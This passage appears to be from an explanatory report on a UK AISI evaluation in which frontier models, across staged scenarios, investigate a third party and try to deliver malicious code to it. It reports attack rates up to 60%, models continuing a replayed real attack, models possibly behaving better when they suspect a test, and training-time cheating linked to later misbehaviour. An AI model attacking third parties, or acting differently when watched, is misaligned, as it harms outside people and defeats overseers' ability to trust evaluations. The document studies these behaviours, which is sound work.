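People also read such results as a warning about more serious behavior. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes this claim. An Anthropic study cited by InternetUA gives some support for a link, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But that study concerns the effects of training, and it doesn't show that a model with five times the cheating rate is five times as likely to do something catastrophic.

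### The investigation of Mythos 5

UK AISI ran its 100 scenarios on eight models, repeating each scenario two to five times. The scenarios track five stages of increasingly unsanctioned behavior, from looking into a third party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
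| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

By the $3/n$ rule, the two zeros are compatible with rates of up to 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. The true upper limits are higher because repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent. The test therefore can't distinguish Opus 5.5 from Opus 5, let alone from Mythos 5.1, whose 0.3% rate comes from one run that showed the behavior.

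Järviniemi and colleagues explain that the rates could be too high if a model correctly concluded that its surroundings were fake and did things it wouldn't do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The rates could also be too low if a model behaved well because it recognized a test of its alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, mentioned it far more often. The researchers therefore can't say with confidence that the newer models are better aligned.

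Test awareness alone could explain the drop from 60% to 0.3% only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in about 99.5% of runs and never attacked in those runs. Some real improvement seems likely, unless the model recognized almost every scenario as a test, perhaps without writing that it had.

Two of the low rates partly reflect limits on what the models could do. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its very long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, and might have attacked more often in a longer test. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, as were Mythos 5's, while GPT-5.6 Sol's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and a more capable model with the same inclinations could attack much more often.

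The researchers also restarted the real incident from just before one of its harmful steps, with simulated tools and varying amounts of added evidence that the people involved were real. They ran ten models 225 times each, and in 42% of all runs the model continued the attack or prepared to. GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often did so, although they had almost never attacked in the invented scenarios. The results differ partly because a restarted model inherits an attack already under way, and because preparing for the next step was enough to count.

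GPT-5.5 thus went from tying for the best score to attacking frequently, but the models ranked first and last stayed the same. Mythos 5 continued most consistently, including in every run with the most added evidence, and Opus 5.5 never continued. However, Mythos 5 was continuing its own plan, while the other models were given someone else's.
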